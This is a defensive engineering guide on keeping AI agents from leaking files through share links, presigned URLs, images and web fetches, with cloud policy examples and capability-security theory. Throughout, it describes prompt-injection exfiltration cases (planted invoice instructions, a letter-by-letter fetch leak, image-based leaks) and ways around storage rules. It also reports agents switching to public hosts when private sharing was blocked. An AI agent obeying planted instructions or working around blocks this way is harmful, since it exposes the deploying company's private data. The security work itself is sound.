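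This would stop the finance agent from following an instruction to sign in to an attacker's Microsoft account and save the files there. An attacker might instead supply a ready-made access token, much as Rehberger supplied an API key. The agent then wouldn't need to sign in, so a header added only at sign-in wouldn't stop the upload. Anthropic's proxy would, because it checks the token on every request.

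Amazon offers a similar control for storage. A company can route its machines' S3 traffic through a private endpoint, a connection that doesn't cross the public internet, and attach a policy to it. The central part of such a policy could look like this:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": "*",
"Action": "s3:*",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "the company's ID",
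    "aws:ResourceOrgID":  "the company's ID"
  }
}
```

The first condition requires the credentials to belong to the company's AWS organisation, so it blocks requests made with an outside key that an attacker gives the agent. The second requires the bucket to belong to the organisation, so it blocks the agent from using its own credentials to copy files into an attacker's bucket. This includes copies that S3 makes internally, where no file data passes through the agent's machine.

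The policy applies only to traffic that uses the endpoint, so the company must also close the ordinary internet route to S3. Some legitimate work will break, because public datasets and suppliers' files may be in other organisations' buckets, and Amazon distributes some software updates from buckets it owns. The company can add exceptions for these, preferably read-only.

An Azure private endpoint leads to just one storage account, so a company can connect the agent to its own account and block the public addresses of all the others.

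None of these account checks stops the finance agent from leaking a link to the company's own files. The agent signs in to the correct tenant, reads from the correct bucket and creates a valid link. The outsider then opens it from another network, where neither the proxy nor the endpoint policy applies. The company needs rules at the storage service to stop that.

### Limiting which addresses an agent may open

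Some agents fetch web pages through their vendor's servers. With Anthropic's web fetch tool, for example, Anthropic makes the request, so the deploying company can't check the destination with its own allowlist or proxy. It has to rely on the tool's own rules.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI checks whether its crawler has already found the exact address in public. A known image on Azure would pass, but the same address with stolen keys added would not. OpenAI also considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate, because trusted sites can redirect to untrusted ones and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

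When an address fails the check, ChatGPT can show the user what information it would send and ask whether to proceed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says this applies to navigation in Atlas, its browser, and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, its research agent. An agent that runs on a schedule, like the finance one, has nobody to ask and would have to block the request.

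As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the session. That makes sense when the user types the address, but it is riskier when the user pastes in a long email from a stranger, because the stranger chose any addresses in it.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and can't construct its own. The addresses must come from user messages, results from tools that the developer's own software runs, or earlier web searches or fetches. The documentation still warns against combining the tool with untrusted input and sensitive data.

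Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack of July 2026 got around this kind of rule because the consumer version of Claude could follow links from pages it had fetched. Paul's coffee-shop website showed Claude a page that other visitors didn't see. The page claimed that an AI assistant had to identify its user to pass a security check, and offered a link for each letter (Willison, 2026).

dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, estimates how much this revealed. Each page offered 27 links (26 letters and a hyphen), so each choice carried about 4.75 bits. The whole attack took about 30 requests, or roughly 143 bits. A 128-bit share token would take 27 requests at the same rate.

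Anthropic fixed the flaw in the Claude app by stopping the tool from following those links. It told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it didn't pay a bounty.

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a more recent version of the documentation, the API still accepts links from earlier fetches by default. Developers who build their own agents on the API may have to turn this off themselves with a setting called `url_sources`.

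The same setting also lets the developer exclude a code tool as a source of addresses that Claude can fetch. By default, Claude can fetch an address that appears in the output of one of the developer's tools, even if the tool only repeats what Claude wrote. An agent could therefore put a stolen token in an address, have the code tool print the address, and then fetch it.

The tool also refuses addresses that are longer than 250 characters or that seem to contain a password or key the user didn't supply. A complete S3 presigned URL is too long, since its standard fields alone take about 266 characters. But the length limit isn't a dependable defence. A SharePoint link may fit within it, and an attacker who already knows the rest of an S3 link needs only the key ID, the signing time and the signature, which total about 100 characters.

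Developers can also limit the number of fetches. At Paul's rate, five fetches would reveal about 24 bits, which leaves a 128-bit token far too hard to guess. Even if each page offered 1,000 links, five fetches would reveal only about 50 bits. However, Anthropic's limit is off by default and applies to each turn of a conversation, so an attacker could collect more of the token over several turns.

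The tighter rules make research harder. An agent that can't follow links can't move through a manual or read the second page of a list unless a search returns the right address. As a compromise, dyb suggests letting the agent follow links only on sites the user has named in that conversation. This should suit questions about a particular product's documentation, but it would do little for open-ended research, where the user doesn't know the useful sites in advance.

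### Blocking external images and previews

Images and link previews can send a stolen link to an attacker without a click, as happened with Copilot Cowork. Blocking them takes less away from users than restricting the agent's browsing does, because they are mostly decorative.

If the agent's output appears on a web page, the site can send the browser a Content-Security-Policy header, which lists where the page may load images and other content from. Microsoft used one in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images after Rehberger reported that they could leak data. Superhuman and Salesforce also used this header, but data still leaked through domains they had left on their lists. The safest list contains only addresses where outsiders can't store files or read logs.

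A company doesn't control the mail programs of everyone who receives its email, so the tool that sends the agent's messages should remove external images. Charts can go inside the message as attachments, which mail programs display without contacting another server. This would also have fixed the finance agent's broken charts without a public repository. If the chat app allows it, the company can turn off previews for the agent's posts.

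These measures stop only automatic requests. Someone can still click a link that carries stolen data, and an outsider who receives the message can copy a bearer URL from the text.

### Choosing controls for the finance agent

The finance agent doesn't need general web access, so its shell can run offline, without AWS credentials and with copies of only the spreadsheets it needs. The agent then can't make direct web requests, use a paste site or sign S3 links. The connectors outside the sandbox should have a short allowlist. A proxy that inspects requests can limit GitHub access to reading the template repository, and block "Anyone" links and invitations to outside accounts in SharePoint. Charts can be sent as attachments.

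The weekly report would still work, but someone would have to maintain the proxy's rules as Microsoft and GitHub change their APIs. This takes work, and mistakes are likely. Anthropic found that the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed, while the established isolation software in its products did not.

Network controls are harder to choose for a research agent because it needs to read unfamiliar sites. It is probably better to keep private files away from that agent than to give it both those files and access to unfamiliar sites and rely on a fetch rule.

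| Control | Creation | Delivery | Redemption by an outsider | Ordinary tasks it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress allowlist | Sees only a connection to a permitted service, or nothing if the agent signs the link itself | Blocks unlisted domains, but not an attacker's account on a listed one | Not seen | Installing software, reading new websites |
| Inspecting proxy | Can block share requests, but can't see local signing | Can check recipients and text, but may miss an encoded link | Not seen | Using programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
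| Sandbox without internet | Blocks share requests from the shell; local signing still works if credentials are inside | Blocks the shell, but not tools outside the sandbox | Not seen | Installing packages, using live data |
| Tenant restriction | Doesn't stop links to the company's own files | Blocks sign-in to an attacker's tenant | Not seen | Working in a client's or partner's tenant |
| Private endpoint policy | Doesn't stop signing | Blocks transfers to outside buckets | Not seen | Reading public datasets and suppliers' buckets, some software updates |
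| URL-fetch rule | Not seen | Blocks newly built addresses, but the choice of pages can still leak data | Not seen | Following links in manuals and long lists |
| Image and preview blocking | Not seen | Blocks automatic loading, but not clicks or links in the text | Not seen | Showing remote charts, logos and previews |

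## Restricting which links can be created and where they work

The storage service handles every request to open a link, including requests from networks the company doesn't control. A rule at the service can therefore stop an outsider from opening a link even after the agent has created and sent it. The rule applies regardless of which tool the agent used or what instructions it followed.

An agent has to request a share link from SharePoint, so SharePoint can block the link's creation. But an agent can sign an S3 URL without contacting S3, so any rule restricting signed URLs has to take effect when someone opens the link.

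### Sharing settings in SharePoint

SharePoint has four levels of outside sharing. An administrator picks one for the whole organisation and can pick a stricter one for a single site.

| Level | Who can receive access | Ordinary work it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Only people in your organization | Members who sign in | Giving an auditor, client or supplier any access |
| Existing guests | Members, and outsiders already in the company's directory | Sharing with a new contact before someone adds them |
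| New and existing guests | Members, and any outsider the sender names, who must verify who they are | Sending one link for people to pass on |
| Anyone | Whoever has the link | None |

The managers who read the weekly report all have accounts, so the finance folder can use the strictest level. The auditor's spreadsheet could go in a separate site that allows sharing with existing guests, once an administrator has added the auditor. The agent couldn't share the spreadsheet with an attacker's address, as long as it can't add guests to the directory. If the site also allowed new guests, a planted instruction could make the agent invite the attacker by email.

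Turning off "Anyone" links also stops the existing ones from working. They may start working again if an administrator later loosens the setting, so it's safer to delete them.

Companies that need anonymous links, for example to send brochures to customers, can allow them on one site that holds nothing private. An administrator can also set a maximum lifetime for the links and make them view-only, which stops outsiders from adding or changing files. The agent can't override either limit. The lifetime limit will eventually break any link printed or put on the company's website.

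The default audience is a much weaker control, because it applies only when a request doesn't specify one. The default would help if the agent's share tool never specifies an audience, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, whose instructions can ask for an "Anyone" link. An agent trying to help the auditor might also request one after learning that the company-only link didn't work.

A site can also let only its owners share files. The finance agent could then save its report as an ordinary member but couldn't share the folder. Employees who aren't owners would also have to ask an owner to share files for them. It's worth testing this setting with the agent's own token, since an application may have permissions that an ordinary member doesn't.

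None of these settings stops the agent from getting pre-authenticated download links, which come with ordinary read access.

### Blocking downloads in SharePoint

SharePoint can keep these links from Copilot Cowork by blocking downloads from a site, as PromptArmor recommends. Copilot can still use the files to answer questions. An administrator turns the policy on with one command:

```
Set-SPOSite -Identity <SiteURL> -BlockDownloadPolicy $true
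```

An administrator can attach the policy to a sensitivity label, a tag that marks how confidential a site is, but Microsoft doesn't offer an organisation-wide switch.

People can then use the site's files only in a browser. They can't download, print or sync them, or move them to another site. They also can't open them in desktop Word, Excel or PowerPoint, because those programs work on a temporary downloaded copy, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use SharePoint Online’s New Block Download Policy* (2023) explains. This would be a serious loss for many finance teams, since Excel in a browser can't run the macros that some spreadsheets depend on.

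The administrator can exempt site owners or chosen groups. But Cowork acts with its user's permissions, so an exemption for the finance team would probably cover the team's Cowork sessions too.

The policy also exempts applications that run in "app-only" mode, meaning they sign in as themselves and not on behalf of a user. Microsoft gives antivirus programs and search crawlers as examples, but a company could build an agent this way too. If the finance agent runs in this mode, it can probably still get download links. If it signs in as a user, the policy may stop it from downloading the spreadsheets it needs for the report. A deployer can check by requesting a file's details with the agent's token and seeing whether the response contains a download link.

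Download blocking therefore suits documents that people mostly read, such as board papers, better than it suits working spreadsheets.

Microsoft has two narrower options. One restricts only unmanaged devices, such as employees' home computers, to the browser. It depends on checks at login, so it probably wouldn't stop an outsider who uses a pre-authenticated link and so never logs in. The other applies to a single view-only share link. Microsoft's *Block downloads for view-only files in SharePoint and OneDrive* says recipients don't see options to download, print or copy the file. They can still read it, so an attacker with an "Anyone" link could photograph the screen.

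### An S3 policy for the finance agent

*Set up private access to an Amazon S3 bucket through a VPC* (Maritsch, Baer and colleagues) notes that presigned URLs work from anywhere on the internet by default. A company can limit where they work by making S3 check which network a request comes from.

Suppose the nightly copy of the finance folder is in a bucket called `finance-copy`, and the agent's machine reaches S3 through a private endpoint. The endpoint policy described earlier controls which buckets the machine can reach. The policy below goes on the bucket instead, so S3 applies it to requests from everywhere:

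```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::finance-copy/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {
        "aws:SourceVpce": "the endpoint's ID"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

- `Version` is the version of Amazon's policy language, not of this policy.
- `Effect` makes this a refusal. In AWS a refusal overrides every permission, so giving the agent a more powerful role wouldn't get around it.
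- `Principal` is the account or role making the request. The asterisk means all of them.
- `Action` covers downloads of current files and of older versions. The policy doesn't affect uploads, so the nightly copy still works. Refusing every action could lock out the administrators, who might be unable to change the policy from their own computers.
- `Resource` covers every file in the bucket.
- `Condition` applies the refusal to any request that didn't come through the named endpoint. A request from the public internet has no endpoint ID at all, and S3 counts that as not matching.

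To test the policy from inside, the deployer has the agent sign a link to a harmless file and open it on the agent's own machine. The request goes through the endpoint and the IDs match, so the policy doesn't refuse it. The agent's role allows it to read the file, so the download starts.

The deployer then opens the same link on a computer outside the company. The signature is valid and the link hasn't expired, but S3 returns a "403 Forbidden" error because the request has no endpoint ID. An attacker who received the link by email would get the same error.

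The policy has less obvious effects on some other requests:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the agent's stolen AWS credentials from home | Refused | The request has no endpoint ID |
| An attacker opens the link through an endpoint in their own AWS account | Refused | The endpoint has a different ID |
| A manager downloads a file through Amazon's website on a laptop | Refused, unless the laptop's traffic goes through the endpoint | S3 can't tell this request from an outsider's by its network |
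| An outsider uses a signed upload link | Accepted, if the signer can write to the bucket | The policy covers only downloads |
| The agent copies a file to another company bucket and signs a link to the copy | Accepted, if the agent can write there and that bucket has no such policy | The agent made the copy through the endpoint |

A resource control policy, which applies to buckets across an organisation, can close the last gap. AWS's *Additional guardrails* notes that these policies don't cover the organisation's management account, so private files shouldn't be stored there.

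The refusal that affects managers is probably the most annoying. The company can avoid it by putting the network condition on the agent's role instead of the bucket. S3 checks a signed link against the signer's permissions, so the agent's links would still fail outside the network, while managers could still download files with their own accounts. But the bucket would then have no protection against links that somebody else signs.

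Some AWS services also read buckets on a user's behalf, for example to run a database query. These requests may not come through the endpoint, so AWS's sample network rule exempts them with the condition `aws:ViaAWSService`. A company without a private endpoint can use `aws:SourceIp`, which checks the request's public IP address. Checking for an office address is less strict, because visitors on the same network may share that address.

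### Refusing presigned URLs or shortening their lives

S3 can also refuse presigned URLs regardless of which network the request comes from. A program normally puts its signature in a request header, a field sent alongside the address, whereas a presigned URL has the signature in the address itself. The `s3:authType` condition distinguishes the two. AWS says that roles for automated work typically don't need presigned URLs, so refusing them would interfere little with the finance agent's work.

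The rule breaks more things when it applies to everyone. People can't upload or download files through the S3 web console, because the console uses presigned URLs. If the rule is in a bucket policy, it also blocks some copies between AWS regions, but an exemption for AWS services fixes that.

AWS's *Amazon S3 Signature Version 4 Authentication Specific Policy Keys* spells the value for presigned URLs in capitals in its list but partly in lower case in a sample policy. The sample's comparison is case-sensitive, so a deployer who copies the wrong spelling could create a rule that blocks nothing. Refusing everything except `REST-HEADER` is safer and also blocks signed upload forms.

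An attacker could get around this rule because, as AWS explains, a program can pass on just the signature, and the recipient can send it in a header. Instructions planted in an invoice could tell the agent to send out the signature. The recipient would need a small program instead of a browser and would have only a short time to use the signature. The network condition is the stronger of the two because it would also refuse this request.

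The weakest of the S3 conditions is `s3:signatureAge`, which limits how long a presigned URL works after the date written in it. AWS's example sets the limit at 900,000 milliseconds, or 15 minutes. That is useful for a link that ends up in an archive or a search engine, but it gives an attacker plenty of time. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, downloading 4 GB takes

4,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 100,000,000 = 320 seconds

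or a little over five minutes. S3 checks the age only at the start of each download, so even a slow connection may be enough.

The signer also chooses a link's date, so an agent with a permanent key could sign 672 links to the same file, one for each quarter of an hour in the coming week. Links signed with temporary credentials stop working when those credentials expire.

The 15-minute limit breaks services that send a link for someone to open later in the day. The S3 website should be unaffected because, according to AWS's *Appendix A*, its links last five minutes. AWS advises against limits below 60 seconds, since small differences between computers' clocks could then make valid requests fail.

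AWS suggests managing exceptions with tags, which are labels on a user or role. For instance, a role tagged `long-presigned-allowed` could be exempt from the age limit. The agent must not be able to change its own tags, or it could exempt itself.

### Blocking public buckets

S3 has a simpler setting called Block Public Access, which blocks anonymous requests. It has been on by default for new buckets since April 2023, according to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site. An administrator can also turn it on for a whole account or organisation, so that it covers buckets an agent creates later.

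S3's setting for blocking public access stops an agent from making a bucket public, provided the agent can't turn it off. The setting doesn't stop presigned URLs, as an answer on AWS re:Post confirms, because S3 treats a signed request as coming from the signer. A deployer who sees "public access: blocked" on the S3 website could easily assume that outsiders can't open anything.

The setting breaks websites and public datasets that a company serves directly from S3. The company can keep those in a separate account that the agent can't use.

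### Account keys in Azure and perimeters at Google

In Azure, an administrator can make a storage account refuse everything signed with its account key. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* says that this blocks every service SAS and account SAS, including existing ones. The setting would have disabled the account SAS link that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data.

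Some Azure services and older programs need the account key and will stop working without it. Azure's website uses the key by default to open file shares, and Cloud Shell, Azure's browser-based command line, keeps its users' files in a file share. Microsoft suggests checking the logs first to see which programs use the key. The logs put all three kinds of SAS in one category, so a large number of SAS requests doesn't necessarily mean that many programs will break.

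The agent shouldn't have a role that can manage the storage account, because such a role usually lets it read the account key and turn key access back on. The company can use Azure Policy, a service that enforces settings, to stop anyone from turning key access back on.

A user delegation SAS still works when the account key is disabled. To stop the agent from creating one, the company can give it a custom role that lets it read blobs but lacks the generateUserDelegationKey permission. Azure's storage firewall can also limit access, including access through signed links, to chosen networks. Like the S3 network condition, it blocks employees and partners on other networks.

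Google's equivalent is a service perimeter, a boundary around a company's cloud projects. Google Cloud says perimeters protect against the use of stolen credentials from unauthorised networks. They also stop programs inside the perimeter from copying files to a public bucket outside it. A signed URL relies on a service account's identity, so a perimeter should also block a link opened from outside, but a deployer should test this.

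A perimeter can't include another organisation's projects, which makes joint work harder. By default it also blocks public buckets that Google owns, so an administrator has to write exceptions before programs inside the perimeter can use them.

### Giving the agent its own account

All these rules are easier to apply if the agent has its own account. An agent that uses an employee's account can read everything anyone has shared with that employee. PromptArmor points out that this includes content from old Teams memberships and SharePoint sites open to the whole company, which the employee may have forgotten about.

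A new account starts with no access. The finance agent could get permission to read the finance site and write to a separate reports site. It could then save its weekly report but couldn't request a share link to the finance folder, because that requires edit access. It also couldn't save a file into a finance folder that already has a public link.

If the agent has a separate account, anyone who can give it a task may be able to see whatever it can read. If a manager isn't allowed to see salaries, an agent that works for that manager shouldn't have access to them either.

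Copilot Cowork and similar assistants have to work with their user's permissions, so the company has to limit what users can reach. SharePoint can restrict a site to members of a chosen group, which blocks anyone outside the group, even if an old share gave them access. An administrator can also ask site owners to review who has access, for up to 100 sites at a time. These reviews take owners' time, and employees may lose access to files they still need.

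Signing an S3 link with short-lived credentials limits the damage if the link leaks. AWS can issue temporary credentials that last only 15 minutes and give access to a single file. The software that creates the links has to request new credentials for each file, which is fine for a weekly report but could exceed AWS's rate limits on a busy service.

This works less well in Azure. The key that signs a user delegation SAS is independent of the login token the agent used to request it. An agent whose login is about to expire can still request a key that lasts a week.

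The agent's shell shouldn't hold any credentials that can sign links, so a connector outside the sandbox has to supply copies of the spreadsheets. Someone has to decide in advance which files the connector may fetch, and the agent can't search the bucket if a task turns out to need another file.

Sometimes a permission that lets an agent get a link can be replaced with one that doesn't. An agent that checks the settings of Lambda functions could use GetFunctionConfiguration instead of GetFunction, whose response includes a link to the function's code.

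### Giving the agent a safe way to share

An agent that can't create a link may look for another host so it can finish its task, as the agents in Glow's PixelLeak cases did when they couldn't attach screenshots privately. A company that only turns off SharePoint links could push its agent towards GitHub or a paste site, where the company has less control and may not notice the leak.

Every prohibition should therefore come with a permitted way to do the same job. The agent also has to know about the alternative, which an error such as "403 Forbidden" doesn't describe. The connector could add a message such as "This site doesn't allow outside links. Save the file to the reports site, or ask an owner to invite the recipient." The agent would then be less likely to treat the refusal as a technical fault to work around.

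| Task | Risky workaround | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Show screenshots to code reviewers | Public repository | Attachment to the private pull request |
| Put a chart in an email | Public image host | Image attached inside the message |
| Send managers a large file | "Anyone" link | Company-only link to the reports site |
| Give the auditor a spreadsheet | "Anyone" link to the folder | Invitation to one file, sent by a site owner |
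| Show colleagues a dashboard | Public web hosting | Internal test site with a company login |

Since 1 September 2026, GitHub's command-line tool has been able to attach images, such as screenshots, and videos to issues, pull requests and comments (GitHub, 2026). Coding agents can use this too if they have write access to the repository. In October, GitHub's *Issue artifacts are now in public preview* (2026) announced a way to attach documents, web pages and links to an issue. An attachment is only as private as the repository, so attaching private files isn't safe when the agent works on a public project.

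The image feature accepts the token from an ordinary GitHub login or a "classic" access token, and either can usually reach many repositories. A company that has given its agent a token for one repository may therefore have to choose between that restriction and the image feature. To keep both, it could have a separate program hold the broader token and upload images only to that repository.

To switch its agents to the new feature, the company has to install version 2.99.0 or later of the tool and delete any skill files that describe the public workaround. The feature doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version companies host themselves, so agents there still need another private place for images.

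For other files, the company can set up an internal staging area, such as a SharePoint site or a web server that requires a company login. The finance agent would put charts and large attachments there and send managers the address. The area should block outside sharing and admit only people entitled to see the files. Deleting files automatically after about 30 days would keep it from becoming a second, less carefully guarded copy of the finance folder, though managers who want to keep a chart would have to save it elsewhere.

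## Designing links that are useless to the wrong holder

Rules at the storage service can make a leaked link fail, but strict rules also shut out people who should have the file. A company can instead design the link so that a copy of it is useless to the wrong person.

Since the 1970s, researchers have argued about whether a system that grants access through tokens can stop those tokens from spreading.

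### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He warned that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly at least leaves wrong answers as evidence.

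One of the leaks he listed resembles a share link. The program creates a temporary file, which it has to be allowed to do, and gives the program's owner access to it. The owner checks for the file from time to time and reads it before the program finishes.

Lampson proposed three rules:

- **Total isolation:** the program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical.
- **Transitivity:** the program may call others, but each of them must be either trusted or confined too.
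- **Masking:** the customer decides what the program puts into any channel that leads outside, such as the bill for its services.

In Lampson's sense, a called program is "trusted" only if the customer believes that it won't leak the data itself and won't help a confined program leak it. SharePoint may well meet the first condition, but it fails the second if it creates an "Anyone" link whenever the finance agent requests one.

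### Hardy's confused deputy

An agent that leaks a file usually has permission to read and share it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy explained how a program can do damage with permissions it needs for its work.

His example came from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics, so the engineers let it write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

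The compiler had permissions from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

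The finance agent is a confused deputy when it obeys a malicious invoice, because the supplier names the folder but the company's token provides the permission. Hardy's remedy would require the supplier to provide the permission too.

The remedy works less well for an agent than for a compiler, because a programmer can write a compiler to use each capability for only one purpose. A language model can't reliably separate the manager's request from the supplier's invoice, so code outside the model has to separate them.

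### Boebert's argument and the reply

A bearer URL is a capability in Hardy's sense. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a machine that controls access only through capabilities can't stop secrets from leaking to people without clearance.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, retell his argument. A computer has a high and a low security level, each with a program and a storage area. Programs may read from their own level or below, and write to their own level or above, so secrets should never move down. But they can:

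1. The low program gets a capability to write to the low area, as it is entitled to.
2. It saves a copy of this capability in the low area.
3. The high program reads the low area, which is allowed, and finds the capability there.
4. The high program reads a secret and uses the capability to write it to the low area.

Rehberger's attack on Claude's code sandbox followed nearly the same steps, with his API key as the capability. A leaked share link transfers the capability in the opposite direction, letting an outsider read a private file directly.

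Miller and colleagues agree that Boebert's example leaks, but say most capability systems don't work that way. In most, the operating system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, and a program needs a separate permission to move them. The high program could then read the text in the low area but couldn't take a capability out of it, so the attack would stop at step 3. They cite a formal proof that any system with independent controls on transferring data and transferring capabilities can enforce confinement.

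In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro blame the negative results on an assumption that access can be controlled only by changing who holds access to what. A trusted program that stands between the holder and the file can also control access.

### Why a URL fails the condition

Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's result holds wherever a system can't tell the transfer of a capability from the transfer of data. This applies to bearer URLs because they are text. Any channel that carries text can carry them, and the company can't reliably block bearer URLs while allowing other text. Mendelsohn relied on the same distinction when comparing them with Unix file handles in the 2014 dispute over the W3C's guidance.

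There are two ways to make a link useless to the wrong holder. The service can require something besides the link, such as a login or a key. Or the company can keep the link away from the agent and give the agent a substitute name that means nothing elsewhere.

Three tests separate the designs:

- **Theft:** someone copies the link or token on its way to the right person.
- **Hijacking:** an attacker's instructions make the agent name the attacker as the recipient.
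- **An honest guest:** the outside auditor needs one spreadsheet and has no account with the company.

A plain bearer link passes only the last.

### Macaroons: conditions a holder can add but not remove

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token, called a macaroon, that carries conditions on its use. Any holder can add a condition before passing the macaroon on, and no recipient can remove that condition.

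Suppose the company runs a file server that accepts macaroons, and wants to give the auditor one spreadsheet for a week. The server has a secret key *K*. It gives the token an ID and applies HMAC, the keyed function that S3 also uses for signing, once for the ID and once for each condition:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token ID)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = audit.xlsx")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 18 December 2026, 17:00")
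s3 = HMAC(s2, recipient condition)
```

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The finished token contains the ID, the three conditions and *s3*, but not *K*, *s0*, *s1* or *s2*.

When someone presents the token, the server repeats the calculation from *K*, compares the result with *s3* and checks that every condition is true. A thief who deletes the recipient condition would have to supply *s2* as the new signature, but the token doesn't contain *s2*, and computing it from *s3* is impractical. Changing the date also fails, because it changes every result after *s1*.

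Adding a condition needs only what the holder already has. The auditor could let an assistant read the file but not change it by computing

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation = read")
```

and passing on the longer token with *s4* in place of *s3*.

The recipient condition is harder, because the file server may have no idea who the auditor is. A macaroon can leave this check to a separate login service:

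1. The program that adds the condition picks a random key *r*. It encrypts *r*, together with the words "user = auditor", so that only the login service can read them. Call the result *c*.
2. It also encrypts *r* with *s2*, which the file server can recompute. Call this *v*. The recipient condition is *v* and *c* together.
3. When the auditor opens the link, the auditor's software sends *c* to the login service, which decrypts it and asks the auditor to log in.
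4. The login service returns a second macaroon as a receipt. Its signature starts from HMAC(*r*, *c*), and it can expire within minutes.
5. The auditor's software ties the receipt to the original token by hashing their signatures together. If the auditor sends both to a dishonest site by mistake, the site can't use the receipt with a different token.
6. The file server recovers *r* from *v*, checks the receipt and sends the file.

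The file server needs no relationship with the login service and doesn't receive the auditor's name. The auditor could use an existing account at the audit firm if the company trusts the firm's login service. This works better for an honest auditor than having to open a new account. It also stops a thief, who can't log in as the auditor.

Whether a token's conditions still protect against misuse when an agent is hijacked depends on who adds them. If the agent holds a token for the whole folder and is supposed to restrict it before sharing, the attacker can instruct it to skip that step or to name the attacker as the recipient. If the company adds the recipient before the agent receives the token, the agent can only restrict the token further.

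Macaroons are fast enough to be practical. In a Python prototype, adding a condition took about 55 microseconds and checking a token about 96. But only the server that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires *K*, and anyone with *K* could also forge one. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, although they can carry the usual fields of OAuth, the common system for giving programs access to accounts. SharePoint and S3 don't issue macaroons, so a deployer would have to put its own software in front of the files.

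### Tokens that require proof of a key

A sender-constrained token works only for a program that can prove it holds a particular secret key. OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to a key.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The program creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. With every request, the program sends the token and a small signed statement. The statement contains the public key and these fields:

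| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| jti | A unique ID | Sending the same statement twice |
| htm | The request method, such as GET | Turning a download into a deletion |
| htu | The address of the request | Using the statement at another address |
| iat | The time of signing | Using an old statement |
| ath | A hash of the access token | Using the statement with another token |

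The service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid statement.

The other method is mutual TLS. *RFC 8705* ties the token to a certificate that the program presents when it opens the encrypted connection. This can fail behind an inspecting proxy, because the proxy would have to hold the certificate's key. DPoP's statement is part of the request, so a proxy can pass it on.

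Both methods protect the agent's own credentials. This is useful because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, agents' tokens tend to last longer than people's and are more likely to pass through untrusted tools. But neither method protects links. If the finance agent uses a DPoP token to ask Microsoft Graph for a file's details, and the response includes a pre-authenticated download link, anyone with that link can download the file without the key that the token requires.

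The private key also has to be somewhere the agent can't read it. Otherwise the agent could leak the key along with the token.

Requiring the holder to prove it has a key doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, because that agent is the rightful holder. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) argues formally that binding a token to its holder limits who can present it but doesn't stop the holder from using it for a request that came from someone else, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

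Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this with five small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models worked on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and read text with malicious instructions on the way. For each model, Hagverdiyev recorded the next request it made and replayed that same request under different kinds of token:

- A broad token let through harmful requests in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model.
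- A token limited to the actions and files the task needed let through none.
- A token with the same limits plus DPoP also let through none.

All the measured protection against a hijacked agent came from the limits on actions and files. DPoP passed its own tests, which included a stolen token used without the key and a reused statement, but it added no measurable protection against hijacking.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the experiment counted a request as harmful only if it went outside the task's permitted actions and files, and the limited tokens blocked exactly those requests. It would not have counted an attack that stayed inside those limits. For example, if the finance agent's task includes sharing the spreadsheet, a token that permits sharing doesn't restrict who receives it.

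The experiment also gives some idea of how much refusals disrupt a task. After a refusal, each model made a safe next move in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the models went on to finish the task correctly.

DPoP and certificates both work poorly for legitimate guests. An ordinary browser doesn't attach a DPoP proof when someone clicks a link, and few auditors have a certificate that a client's file server would accept.

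### Login, single use and network limits

The simplest protection is a link that requires a particular person to log in, such as SharePoint's "Specific people" link. An attacker who steals only the link can't open the file. A guest without an account can often confirm an email address with a code instead, but so can anyone who can read the guest's mailbox. The protection is weak if the agent decides who gets access, because an attacker who hijacks the agent could make it choose them as the recipient.

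A one-time link stops working after its first use. S3's presigned URLs can't do this, so the company needs a small service that counts uses and serves the file. If the auditor opens the link first, later copies in mail archives are useless. If a thief opens it first, the auditor finds that it no longer works and may report the problem, which at least warns the company. Mail filters that open links to check them can also use up the link before the auditor does. The service can reduce this problem by showing a page with a button and counting only the click.

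A single-use link does nothing against a hijacked agent, because the attacker can be the first to use it.

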